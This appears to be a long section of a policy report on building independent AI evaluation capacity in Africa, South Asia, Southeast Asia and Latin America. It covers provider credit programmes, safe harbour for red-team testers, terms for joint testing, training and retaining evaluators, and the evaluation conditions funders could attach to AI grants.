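Companies have expanded free access in 2026, but mainly for scientists who use AI in their own research. In July, OpenAI announced free access through 2027 for 100,000 academics, each of whom can invite four colleagues, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). The programme covers researchers at selected academic institutions, as OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) explains, so groups such as Tattle would probably not qualify. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026) describes a similar promotion that gives laboratories and research groups free standard accounts. These accounts may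 help researchers write code or analyse results, but running a benchmark usually requires automated access to send thousands of prompts.

### How dependence can soften findings

A company that gives researchers free credits can influence their evaluations without censoring or requesting anything. Researchers who need the credits have a reason to choose subjects the company likes. They may avoid harsh tests that could get their account suspended, and they may describe a failure more gently if they plan to apply again. Readers of the published paper would not see what the team decided not to test.

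Closer collaboration creates further risks. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) warns that when company scientists see the results first, a team may quietly change or abandon the project. It adds that not all researchers declare past funding or special access to data as a competing interest. Readers may therefore be unable to tell that the evaluated company helped.

Good evidence links funding to results in other fields. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites a review of nutrition research in which studies fully funded by industry were seven times as likely as those without industry money to report favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions. Companies may have chosen to fund studies likely to go well, so this does not prove that the money changed what researchers wrote. Full funding is also a much stronger inducement than $1,000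 in credits.

Adan and colleagues document no case in which an African team softened or withheld a finding. The Uhura team published its results despite its ties to OpenAI. The danger is plausible, but nobody has measured its size in AI evaluation. Evaluators can reduce it with little effort by publishing their test plan before testing and declaring free credits as they would cash.

A team can also pay for access instead of using free credits. A foundation could easily cover the cost of running a simple benchmark. But the team would still have to follow the provider's usage policy and could still lose its account.

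### Legal protection for testers

A safety test can look like abuse to the company that provides the model. The African Trust and Safety benchmark consists of 4,216 attacks, so anyone who runs it sends the provider thousands of prompts designed to make a model misbehave. Anthropic says it takes action when a certain share of an organisation's prompts violate Anthropic's policy, and researchers in its credit programme get no exemption. People who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can request an exemption through that employee. This favours researchers with contacts at the company, who are probably rarer in Kampala than in San Francisco. Anthropic also directs researchers who study jailbreaking to a separate programme that pays for reports of flaws.

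Critics of such policies have proposed a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that none of seven leading developers gave outside researchers comprehensive protection. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes that companies protect good-faith research even when it exposes them to criticism. Researchers would have to protect privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the service. A talk on the proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, explains that less prominent researchers fear losing their accounts or their chances of a job at these companies.

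The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that some AI research may still be illegal in the United States under laws against hacking and bypassing copyright protection. In 2022, the US Justice Department stopped charging good-faith security researchers under the main anti-hacking law, CyberScoop reports. That policy does not prevent companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts.

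Protection against lawsuits alone would therefore leave testers exposed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that a safe harbour also cover account suspensions, and that researchers be required to show they followed its conditions if challenged. These conditions address companies' reasonable concern that malicious users could claim to be researchers. The paper also notes that companies can offer this protection by contract without waiting for a new law. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* adds that protection gives evaluators less reason to narrow their tests or soften their conclusions.

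In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it agrees not to take legal action against good-faith researchers and exempts them from some of its terms of service. The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls. If a Kenyan bank adopted it for a chatbot built on another company's model, the model's developer could still suspend the account.

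The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes the code as voluntary but the default way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety section, the text of which is in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commit to giving enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable public models, and to versions with the fewest safeguards. The companies may not retaliate legally or technically against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days.

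This measure does not require evaluators to be based in Europe, so teams in the four regions could apply, though each company sets its own selection criteria. It covers only severe, large-scale risks from the most advanced models, and a company may be exempt if its model is about as safe as one already judged safe. A test of whether a model helps with biological weapons when asked in Swahili might qualify, but a test of whether it gives bad farming advice probably would not. Local evaluators would need a broader promise for much of the work that only they are likely to do.

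A safe harbour would let evaluators run harsher tests and publish with less fear, but it would not give them credits, computing or a say in how answers are scored in a joint exercise.

### Terms for fairer joint testing

Adan and colleagues propose five conditions for joint exercises and access programmes, and compare them with Kenya's role in the agentic exercise.

| Condition | Kenya's position |
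|---|---|
| Each participant leads at least one type of harm or group of tasks, including the scoring | Partly met: Kenya wrote tasks but did not set the scoring |
| Each participant gets models and computing directly | Not met: Singapore ran Kenya's tasks |
| Participants have written access terms that last several years | No public evidence |
| Tasks reflect participants' own risks, and organisers check judge models in each language | Partly met: Kenya added regional tasks, but the judges were unreliable in Kiswahili |
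| Participants may publish separately and keep using the data and tools | Partly met: Kenyan staff were co-authors but had no documented right to reuse the material |

The right to publish separately and reuse the material would cost almost nothing, so there is little excuse for leaving it out. Direct access would cost more but should still be affordable, because the fraud and leak tests had fewer than 160 tasks per language. Singapore's testing software is free, but Kenya would also need the test data, access to the models and staff time.

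Leadership is harder to share. The agentic exercise had nine participants but only three risk areas, so not every participant could have led one. Having each participant lead a small group of tasks is more realistic. Kenya, for example, could have set the scoring for its own ten tasks.

Organisers can divide the tasks among institutes without making the results harder to compare. One institute could run a common set of tasks with fixed settings, while each participating institute ran its own group of tasks and repeated a sample of the common set. If the repeated scores differed from the originals, the institutes would know to check the set-up for errors before publishing.

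## Training evaluators and keeping them in the region

If Kenya won the right to run and score its own tasks in a joint exercise, it would need staff to do the work. Few people in the underrepresented regions test AI systems for a living, and those who learn how can often earn more abroad. A growing number of programmes train people in these regions in AI safety, but most teach research or policy, and there is little public evidence of what their trainees do a few years later.

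### The skills a team needs

An evaluation team needs technical skills, but it also needs to know a language, a legal system and the sector that uses the AI.

| Skill | What the team uses it for |
|---|---|
| Machine learning and programming | Running models, recording settings, examining a system's code and data |
| Statistics | Choosing the number of prompts, correcting a judge model's errors, comparing groups |
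| Native-language annotation | Writing prompts, labelling answers, checking translations |
| Law | Negotiating access, protecting personal records, deciding what is illegal locally |
| Social science | Finding out which harms people suffer and how staff use a system |
| Knowledge of the sector | Recognising a dangerous medical answer or a useless alert |

For the Partnership on AI brief, Dias drew on interviews with 20 practitioners in Africa, Latin America, and East and Southeast Asia. The brief concludes that specialist skills are scarce in rich countries and far rarer in developing ones. Training costs more than many people can afford, and there are few relevant courses. Interviewees also said that public research funding often undervalues ethics, social science and law. The brief does not estimate the shortage in each field, so a funder could not use it to choose between training statisticians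 and training lawyers. Its interviews also left out South Asia.

The shortage of annotators is probably due mainly to a lack of money and organisation. Tens of millions of people speak Telugu, yet the second joint exercise had only one Telugu annotator. Teaching a fluent speaker to use a scoring guide takes much less time than training a statistician.

Practical auditing experience is scarce everywhere. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a 2022 survey in which only 37 per cent of people who described themselves as working in algorithmic auditing had ever taken part in an audit. A certificate is therefore weak evidence that someone can carry out an audit.

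### Short courses for officials

AI Safety Asia trains government officials in Southeast Asia. In Indonesia it offered a two-day course for directorate-level officials and a four-day course for senior managers who implement AI policy. The longer course covered discrimination, unequal access and risks from the most advanced models. Dias does not report the number of participants, the cost or any later results.

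Some African courses last longer. The OpenSchool Initiative graduated 55 policymakers and institutional leaders from 22 countries after a four-month fellowship in AI literacy, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). The Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation that works mainly on Africa, runs certificate courses with three South African universities: a week on human rights, five weeks on ethics and policy, and ten lectures on economics. The organisation has trained more than 150 people, according to its *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026). It also planned a free online course for 200 people and accepted more than 1,000 registrations, though registrations do not show how many people finished.

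Officials who take these courses will rarely test a model themselves, but two days is enough to teach someone to ask for error rates in each local language before a ministry buys a system. A useful measure of such a course would be how many participants' ministries commission a test within two years.

### Fellowships and mentoring

A fellowship pays people to work on a research project for a few months, usually under an experienced mentor. ILINA, one of the older African examples, began in 2022 and holds its in-person seminar in Nairobi. According to ILINA Program, the 2024 fellows took a 12-week seminar, then worked on a project for about three months, at least 20 hours a week, and were each paid $3,500. *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, a crowdfunding appeal on Manifund, sought enough to pay each fellow $12,000, in line with similar fellowships elsewhere.

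ILINA's money comes largely from foreign donors concerned about catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy, an American funder, recommended 294,000 dollars for ILINA's founder, Cecil Abungu, to organise a fellowship for students and recent graduates in English-speaking Africa. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists 369,000 dollars for ILINA and 336,000 for the Singapore AI Safety Hub. These two sums make up about 2 per cent of the 34.33 million dollars recommended in that round.

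The fellows' research topics reflect these concerns. ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* sought research on preventing biological attacks and on persuading governments in the Global South to worry more about existential risks. ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* also invites projects that turn evaluation results into policy advice for African countries. These projects are closer to local evaluation, but they still need someone to produce the results.

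Former participants have joined other programmes, including the research fellowship at GovAI, a British institute. In its fundraising appeal, ILINA cites places on top fellowships and jobs at leading AI governance organisations as evidence of success. These examples come without totals and do not show whether anyone left Africa.

The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship in Cape Town ran for three months and ended in April 2026. The UCT AI Initiative's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025) advertised 12 places, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that ten fellows took part, about 1% of applicants. They came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland. One fellow built a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can identify when they may share private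 information. The foundation's announcement does not cover what the fellows did next.

Each fellowship place cost about 20,500 dollars, according to Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*. At that rate, the ten places cost roughly 205,000 dollars. Stipends made up 46 per cent of the cost of each place and computing only 2 per cent, or about 410 dollars. The Cooperative AI Foundation set the research themes, and none of them concerned African languages or public services.

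AI Safety East Africa, a volunteer group, had far less money. It trained 40 people from six countries in 2025, and 22 finished. Kyalo explains in the group's Manifund appeal, *AI Safety East Africa (AISEA)*, that several promising projects then stalled because the group could not support them. Kyalo asked for 5,000 dollars, a quarter of the cost of one place in Cape Town. The appeal had raised nothing with 29 days left before its deadline in February 2026.

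Other schemes place people in local universities, which gives them more reason to stay. Research ICT Africa's *RIA Announces 2026 Africa Just AI Conference Fellows* (2026) describes four three-month fellowships for people who have a doctorate, or are working on one, at a university in Southern Africa. African Technology Policy Studies Network's *Call for Applications* offers doctoral and postdoctoral places in AI at African universities, funded by the Carnegie Corporation of New York until September 2028. Neither scheme specifically trains evaluators, but a doctorate can teach the statistics and machine learning that a short fellowship cannot.

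In India and Latin America, some people learn evaluation by taking part in it. Tattle's paid workshops, for example, taught social workers and journalists to write prompts in Hindi. Somos Civic Lab is developing a kind of red teaming for Latin America that includes teaching policymakers and affected communities about AI and inviting developers and deployers to keep improving the systems.

### Research communities, hubs and networks

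Masakhane's members gain experience by building datasets and benchmarks together. At the New Delhi launch that Digital Watch covered, the director of its African Languages Hub said it works on 50 of Africa's more than 2,000 documented languages. This figure does not measure how many members can run a safety test or earn a living from the work.

A university can offer degrees and longer contracts. The University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance launched the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security in October 2025. Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's foreign ministry fund it through their AI4D programme. IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI* calls it the programme's twelfth laboratory in sub-Saharan Africa and the first dedicated to policy and governance. The announcement does not give the hub's budget.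 The more than 5 million Canadian dollars it mentions is for a separate alliance that studies whether AI tools improve people's lives, and the £1 million in the UK government announcement is also for that work.

The UCT AI Initiative, which leads the hub, aims to train at least 20 researchers from seven or more countries, produce at least six publications and influence policy in two countries. Its *About the Hub* lists research opportunities for 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student, along with plans for red-teaming workshops and quarterly hackathons.

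The results so far are more modest. The account of the hub in the Global Center's annual report describes a project with community organisations to classify and record the harms that AI causes women and girls, but gives no number of trainees. In August 2026 the university was still recruiting for a master's fellowship in AI governance and harm mapping, in a call that appears beside UCT AI Initiative's *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety* (2025). It is too early to judge where the hub's graduates go.

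The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI connects 15 existing organisations, including Digital Futures Lab, Karya, Masakhane's language hub, Malaysia's Khazanah Research Institute and a laboratory belonging to the technology company Cognizant. The title of its launch event used a different name, the Global South AI Safety Research Network. At the launch, Urvashi Aneja announced five projects for the following year, on multilingual benchmarks, gender harms, public procurement, evaluation methods and health information systems.

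Networks can share methods and find partners in other countries, but they also take up their members' time. Balaraman Ravindran, who leads a founding member at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, warned at the launch that several similar networks were starting at once and might compete. Networks' outputs can also overlap. The Global Center is working on a classification of gender harms through both the Cape Town hub and this network, so anyone adding up results could count the same work twice.

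### Jobs in public institutes

A public institute can offer permanent jobs, which most of these programmes lack. Kenya takes part in the international network of safety institutes, and its communications regulator has set up a sandbox, a supervised setting for trying out new AI applications. But Orembo argues that Kenya still needs the technical capacity to evaluate imported models and conduct independent tests. Kimaiyo (2026) reports in *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* that the government was still working towards an AI policy in September.

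The 2 million dollars that India set aside for trust and safety would pay for about 148,000 hours of annotation at Tattle's rate of 13.50 dollars an hour, or roughly 74 full-time annotators for a year. This is only an illustration, because the allocation has to cover other work too, but it suggests that India could create many evaluation jobs with a small part of its AI budget.

### Whether training or paid work should come first

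Those who want to start with training argue that a country cannot test AI systems without people who know how. Dias recommends investing in universities, professional training and online courses, along with computing and funding. Galdon Clavell and Magaard expect the skills to follow once someone requires evaluations and pays for them.

Many people seem to want to do this work. More than 1,000 applied for the Cape Town fellowship, and another 1,000 applied to collect data for the Global Index on Responsible AI, which took on about 150. Both drew applicants from around the world, some of whom may not have been able to do the work, but the numbers suggest that a lack of places and paid work holds back many people who are already keen. The stalled projects in East Africa are more direct evidence, because the people behind them had finished their training and had work they wanted to do.

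However, one of Dias's interviewees said that in the Global South, mainly companies with foreign clients have their AI systems checked, because laws such as the EU's AI Act require it. AI Safety South Africa, which ran the Cape Town fellowship, also found a customer abroad. Its director led a team that completed four paid assignments for Britain's AI Security Institute, and the group won a British grant of 134,000 dollars for research on evaluation methods. This money created work in Cape Town on topics that the British funders chose.

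Demand for evaluations does not necessarily create local evaluators, however. When the Inter-American Development Bank paid for an audit of Robot Laura, the Spanish auditor Eticas did the work. In 2025 Singapore matched 17 organisations that use AI with 16 specialist testers from nine locations. One tester, a Canadian and Swedish company, worked with a Taiwanese firm that has customers in Southeast Asia. If a government suddenly required audits before anyone local had done one, foreign firms would probably win most of the contracts.

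Eticas's experience also suggests that occasional contracts are not enough. Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that they wanted to build lasting audit capacity in the four regions but had to rely on scattered funding. A local firm would find it even harder to keep a statistician on the payroll between audits.

Training evaluators without creating local jobs for them may encourage them to leave. Dias reports a persistent brain drain towards countries with higher pay and better careers. Some programmes openly prepare people for an international field. AI Safety Hub Nigeria says it aims to build a pipeline from Nigeria and Africa into global AI safety. AI Safety South Africa says it has helped at least ten people change careers, and its examples include a software engineer at BlueDot Impact, a British training organisation, and a fellow at MATS, an American research programme.

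The region can still benefit from such moves, since someone can work for a foreign employer from home, return with better skills or mentor others from abroad. The Cape Town fellowship also brought researchers into Africa, and its organisers promote the city as a cheaper base for people who struggle to get British or American visas. None of these programmes has published enough about its alumni to show how many leave permanently, so the link between training and emigration is plausible but unmeasured.

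On balance, the evidence favours training people on paid evaluations, with enough work to keep them employed afterwards. An experienced foreign auditor could lead the first audit with local staff, who would then lead the second. But statistics and machine learning take years to learn, so universities need to teach them before the contracts start.

### One regional institute or many national ones

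Orembo doubts that all 54 African countries could build their own sophisticated evaluation institutes, and proposes a single one under the African Union that would pool scarce specialists. In a hypothetical example, a technical team of six in every country would require 324 people, while a regional team of 24, plus two people in each country to handle languages, law and access, would require 132.

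Some skills are easier to pool than others. A statistician can help teams in Ghana and Zambia in the same month. A regional institute could also share Swahili annotators among several East African countries where Swahili is spoken. Knowledge of a country's welfare rules or courts is much harder to share.

Rules on personal records are another obstacle. Dias describes an AI research organisation in Kenya whose work had to satisfy the country's data protection act and rules elsewhere in the region that require data to stay within national borders. It turned to federated learning, which trains a model without moving data off the devices that hold them, but this was difficult and expensive. A regional institute would face the same rules in many countries, so it would often have to send its software to wherever the records are held and rely on local staff to run it.

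A government that helps fund the institute may refuse to let it examine the country's welfare system. Talented people might also leave smaller countries for the city that hosts the institute. Orembo wants civil society groups to be an integral part of the institute because they often see harms first, and they would also give evaluators some independence from governments.

A small regional institute with staff in each country therefore looks more practical than a single large office or 54 separate ones. The regional team could test models, maintain software and check statistics, while national staff could recruit annotators, negotiate access and audit local systems. Countries with enough specialists, such as Kenya or South Africa, could still have their own institutes.

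Singapore has a strong institute that could train staff from neighbouring countries. In Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy suggested that Western countries share staff with Southeast Asia. Such exchanges could give people experience abroad while they keep their jobs at home. In the same discussion, Craig Ramlal of the University of the West Indies called for local AI capacity in the Caribbean. His university already serves many small countries there, so it could host a shared team more easily than each government could build its own.

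### How to measure lasting capacity

Most programmes count participants, courses or events, but a region that wants to do its own testing needs to know what the participants go on to do.

| Measure | What counts |
|---|---|
| Evaluations led locally | A team in the region chose the harms and the scoring and wrote up the results |
| Evaluations rerun | Someone else in the region repeated the test, on the same model or a newer one |
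| Evaluations published | The team released its method and results, including unfavourable ones |
| Staff retained | Three years after training began, the person has paid evaluation work in the region |

A local rerun of a test is a particularly good sign because it shows that someone other than the person who built the test has the skill. Unlike a successful workshop, a rerun also requires usable records and continued access to models.

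Programmes should calculate retention from everyone who started. If 11 of the people AI Safety East Africa trained were still evaluating AI in the region after three years, that would be half of the 22 who finished but only 28 per cent of the 40 who began. Programmes should separately count people who work from home for a foreign employer, since they have stayed in the region but may not be available to test its systems.

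Selection can make a programme look better than it is. The Cape Town fellowship accepted about 1 per cent of its applicants, who included people who had published at leading AI conferences, so its fellows might well have succeeded without it. The organisers could track applicants who narrowly missed a place and compare their careers with those of the fellows. Even then, with ten fellows, one person changes the retention rate by ten percentage points, so results from several years would be more reliable than results from one.

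Three-year results also arrive after many grants have ended. Anyone who takes up a Carnegie-funded place in 2026 will reach the three-year mark in 2029, after the project closes, so the follow-up needs money set aside at the start. The results would let funders compare programmes by the cost of each person who stays in the work. If a programme trained ten fellows at 20,500 dollars each, the cost per fellow still evaluating AI in the region after three years would be 41,000 dollars if five remained and 102,500 dollars if only two did.

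## What funders would need to do

Trained evaluators stay in the field only if someone keeps paying for their work. In the four regions, the funder is usually a development bank, an aid agency or a foundation. These funders now spend heavily on AI, but little of the money visibly goes to testing the systems they fund.

### Where the money goes

Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate dedicated funding for AI in development at $350 million to $600 million a year, concentrated in about a dozen institutions. They do not explain how they reached this range, and it is probably already too low. In September 2026 the Gates Foundation alone promised at least $1 billion over two years, or about $500 million a year, although some of it will go to American classrooms.

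| Programme | Size | Main purpose | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates Foundation's AI pledge | At least $1 billion over two years | Education, health, farming, language data | No separate budget line |
| Anthropic and the Gates Foundation | $200 million over four years in grants, credits and technical support | Health, education, farming | Includes some benchmarks |
| LINGUA Africa | 26 projects with up to $250,000 each in cash, plus credits | African-language data and tools | Benchmarks could apply |
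| Current AI | $400 million at launch in 2025; target of $2.5 billion over five years | AI in the public interest | No known requirement |
| Humanity AI | $500 million over five years from ten foundations | AI in the public interest | No known requirement |
| UN Global Fund for AI | Planned | Skills, computing, data, models | Not yet settled |

Adding these sums together could count some money more than once, because the Gates Foundation is a partner in the first three programmes.

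The Gates Foundation will spend 40 per cent of its $1 billion commitment on education, 40 per cent on health and 10 per cent on agriculture, according to Hindustan Times' *Gates Foundation commits $1 billion to help build and deliver equitable AI*. The last 10 per cent will pay for a "digital foundation" that includes datasets in neglected languages. Some projects may test their own tools, but The Korea Times' *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality, pledges $1 bil. for access* (2026) describes the funder as less focused on safeguards than on spreading AI's benefits.

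LINGUA Africa is a joint programme of Masakhane's language hub, Microsoft, the Gates Foundation and Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. According to ICTworks, data projects could get up to $50,000 in cash and the same in computing credits. The limits were $100,000 of each for models, tools and benchmarks, and $250,000 in cash and $400,000 in credits for applications in real settings.

Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* lists 26 projects, about 3 per cent of the more than 800 applications reported in the Masakhane African Languages Hub's *announcement successful applicants*. None of the project titles mentions a benchmark, an evaluation or an audit, though titles can omit a lot and some teams will surely test what they build. Several projects use AI in sensitive settings, including telemedicine in Sierra Leone, a tutor for community health workers in Rwanda, and legal help for women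 and girls in Malawi. Those systems need outside testing more than a collection of recorded speech does.

An earlier call from the same hub, in January 2026, more clearly offered money for evaluation. Most of the call concerned datasets, but one of its three strands was for studies that benchmark AI in real use. Google.org, the Gates Foundation, Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO) supported the call, according to HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative to scale AI* (2026). The Canadian and British funders also support the AI safety hub in Cape Town.

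Development banks and agencies have paid for most of the audits and assessments described earlier, one project at a time. Their AI programmes are now growing. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme began carrying out a joint initiative in October, starting with five countries (Whitehead, *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*, 2026). In Malawi, the World Bank is working with Gates Foundation support to get the Chichewa language into AI models (Whitehead, *World Bank and Gates Foundation Launch Initiative to Bring Chichewa Into AI*, 2026).

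Philanthropists who worry about catastrophic AI risks are the funders most interested in safety testing, but their known grants in these regions mainly support fellowships and hubs, such as ILINA and the Singapore AI Safety Hub.

The UN fund could matter most to countries that private donors overlook. Dias describes it as a pooled fund that would give every country a minimum level of skills, computing, data and models, and recommends making AI assurance a core part of it. The UN was still preparing the fund in early 2026, and it does not appear to have opened since.

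No funder seems to publish the share of its AI funding that goes to evaluation. The closest figures come from governments, and in India and Brazil the share for oversight is below 0.5 per cent. Budget lines and project titles suggest that foundations spend a small share on evaluation, but they are not enough to calculate a percentage.

### Whether any major funder requires evaluation

Galdon Clavell and Magaard write that, to their knowledge, no major funder requires independent evaluation as a condition of funding. They point out that the World Bank's Environmental and Social Framework, the rules for its borrowers, does not mention AI. They also cite a review of two decades of European Union research funding, in which fewer than a third of AI-related calls referred to trustworthiness, privacy or ethics.

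This evidence makes the claim plausible but does not prove it. The source does not name the dozen institutions or describe any review of grant agreements, which are often confidential. General rules on social risk could cover an AI project without using the term. Eticas sells audits, so it would gain if funders accepted the argument. The claim also predates the current version, from October, of the Gates Foundation's *Principles guiding our work with AI* (2026), although a statement of principles binds grantees only if their agreements include it.

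The closest thing to a counter-example comes from Eticas itself, which in 2020 screened AI projects seeking money from the Inter-American Development Bank to expand during the pandemic. The bank later adopted the screen as a permanent internal tool. This is a real condition on funding, but a funder that checks proposals itself, before a system is in use, gets no independent evidence of how the system later treats people.

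Funders could require projects to publish test results. This would be no more unusual than LINGUA Africa's requirement that every project, including those with the smallest grants, release its resources under an open licence.

### What a grant agreement should contain

Galdon Clavell and Magaard propose five conditions, which they say would work equally well in a grant, a loan, a procurement contract or a national budget.

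| Condition | What it would mean in practice |
|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | Outsiders test the system from design through use, in proportion to its power over people, and the deployment budget pays |
| Attention to impacts | Evaluators study what happens to the people affected, with help from communities and local experts |
| Use of existing procedures | The funder considers AI risk when it vets grantees and when it evaluates its programmes |
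| Guaranteed publication | The parties agree to publish before anyone knows the results |
| Open tools | The money pays for tests and data that work with any company's model |

The third condition is probably the cheapest to meet. Development funders already test whether a service helped by comparing people who received it with people who did not. A foundation running such a study of an AI tutor can also measure the tutor's error rates for each language and group of pupils at little extra cost.

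These conditions would create demand for evaluation but do less about who controls it. Evidence from African projects suggests three additions: several years of core funding, computing that the evaluator controls, and no veto over publication.

Core funding pays for an organisation rather than a single project. All twelve African projects that Adan and colleagues studied ran on temporary resources, and none had all three of dedicated computing, a permanent team and a multi-year mandate. Most philanthropic grants last only one to three years, according to a white paper from the Emirates Foundation and its partners, which also recommends that philanthropy fund independent evaluation. Khaleej Times reported the white paper's launch in *61% of the world's venture capital now goes to AI* (2026).

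Longer grants to African organisations are possible. The Gates Foundation's *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025) records a 40-month grant of $4,998,785 to the foundation of that name in Kilifi, Kenya. The money is for language models and tools, but a funder could use the same terms for an evaluation team.

A long grant from one donor can still end early. Galdon Clavell and Magaard present the Demographic and Health Surveys as a model for AI. These surveys had used American aid money to produce comparable health data in some ninety countries since 1984, but the United States cut off that money in 2025. Two or three funders whose grants end at different times would be safer.

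The second addition can be as simple as giving cash instead of computing credits. Adan and colleagues count computing bought with a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own, because no provider can withdraw the grant at its discretion. Cash also lets a team switch suppliers.

The ban on vetoes on publication has to cover the funder as well as the grantee. The funder of the child-welfare audit had pushed for it to be done, yet the report was never published. An agreement could give both a month to point out personal or confidential information, after which the evaluator would be free to publish.

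Some people will reasonably object that such conditions let foreign donors dictate policy. If a foundation in Seattle chose the harms, the tests and the evaluator, it would recreate the dependence that Adan and colleagues criticise. Dias also warns that countries that rely on foreign aid have little power to resist outside pressure. A fairer agreement would require a published evaluation but leave the choice of harms and measures to people in the country. Governments can also write the same terms into their own purchasing rules, so that the requirement no longer comes from a foreign donor.

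Evaluators may try to please whoever pays them. Funders want their projects to succeed, so an evaluator hired by the funder instead of the developer still has a conflict of interest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had some of their measurements repeated. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

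AI audits are harder to recheck than measurements of chimney emissions, and few countries in these regions have enough auditors to choose them by lottery for each audit. Several funders could still pay into one pool, let a regional panel assign the work, and fix the fee before anyone sees the results.

### Philanthropy backed by AI companies

AI companies increasingly supply part of the philanthropic money. Anthropic's partnership with the Gates Foundation combines grants, technical support and credits for Anthropic's models, according to CDO Magazine's *Gates Foundation and Anthropic Launch $200 Million Partnership to Expand AI Access* (2026). OpenAI and the foundation have committed $50 million to train health workers in Rwandan clinics, and The Korea Times reports that the pilot will soon expand to other African countries.

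Galdon Clavell and Magaard accept that the Anthropic partnership will pay for real services and public datasets. They worry that a generation of health, education and farming projects will depend on one commercial model, that the company selling the model will also write the benchmarks for it, and that the projects' future will be uncertain when the subsidy ends. The partners plan to share datasets and benchmarks as public resources, which could ease the second worry because a public benchmark can also test a rival's model. But the company would still have influenced which failures the benchmark tests for.

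Cloud credits can also tie a project to the donor. At the top level of LINGUA Africa, credits for Microsoft's and Google's cloud services make up as much as $400,000 of a $650,000 package, and some winners received only credits. A team that builds on these services for two years may find it expensive to switch.

Turning down the company's money would be a poor choice where nobody else offers any. Funders can instead insist that someone without ties to the company evaluates each system, and that the team tries its main tasks on at least one other model, preferably one with open weights. They should also ask for the full price of running the service without credits, so that a clinic that could not afford it finds out before it relies on the system.

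### What the precedents support

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that conditions like these have changed other fields, and their best evidence comes from medicine. In 2005, medical journal editors made registering a trial a condition of publishing it. Registrations on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American register, tripled within two years. Galdon Clavell and Magaard add that the share of large, publicly funded heart trials with positive results fell from 57 per cent before mandatory registration to 8 per cent after it.

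*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 30 trials published before 2000 with 25 published later, and found that the number with positive results fell from 17 to 2. That fall is striking, but it rests on few trials. The journal editors' rule cannot explain all of it, because the editors acted five years after the dividing line between the two groups. Researchers who registered a trial had to name their main outcome in advance, so they could no longer pick whichever one looked best afterwards. This is a convincing explanation, but comparing two periods cannot rule out others, such as better standard care that left new treatments less room to improve on it.

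Evaluators of AI may also be tempted to choose the measures that make a system look best. The developers of the child-welfare system chose the target that their model predicted best, and they reported a figure that didn't show how many children it missed. This would have been much harder if a funder had required them to register the harm, the alert threshold and the main error rate beforehand. Registration is also cheap, since it takes a form and a public website.

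The analogy with study registration is weaker as an argument for compulsory audits. Registration makes researchers more honest about studies they already want to do, whereas an AI developer may prefer to avoid an audit. Journal editors also controlled publication, which almost every researcher needed. A ministry that dislikes a foundation's terms may find the money elsewhere, so conditions will work best where the main funders agree on them.

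Once funders tied grant payments to their requirement that researchers make papers free to read, more than 80 per cent complied. An AI funder could likewise hold back the last instalment of a grant until the evaluation is public.

The Equator Principles are a closer match for development banks. Banks adopted them in 2003 to make borrowers assess the environmental and social effects of their projects. Galdon Clavell and Magaard credit the principles with creating new professions in the four regions, which supports their view that capacity follows funded demand. They offer no evidence that the assessments reduced harm. The borrower, who wants the loan, also carries out the assessment or hires someone to do it. American securities law has a similar flaw. It turned financial auditing into a large industry in the 1930s, but companies still pay the firms that check their accounts. AI funders should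 also make funding conditional on an audit, but the recipient should not hire the auditor.

New York City's Local Law 144, which requires the yearly bias audits of hiring software described earlier, shows what happens when a requirement is easy to satisfy or avoid. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their software, so a missing audit does not prove a violation. The audits it found compare overall selection rates, and a system can pass that comparison while failing a particular group at a particular stage.

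A funder can avoid each of these weaknesses. It can decide for itself which systems the condition covers and name them in the grant. It can also ask for error counts for every group rather than one overall ratio, and require the grantee to publish a reply with dates for any corrections. Some grantees will still treat the exercise as paperwork, so a second test after the corrections is more useful than a longer first report.

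### A three-year budget for one team

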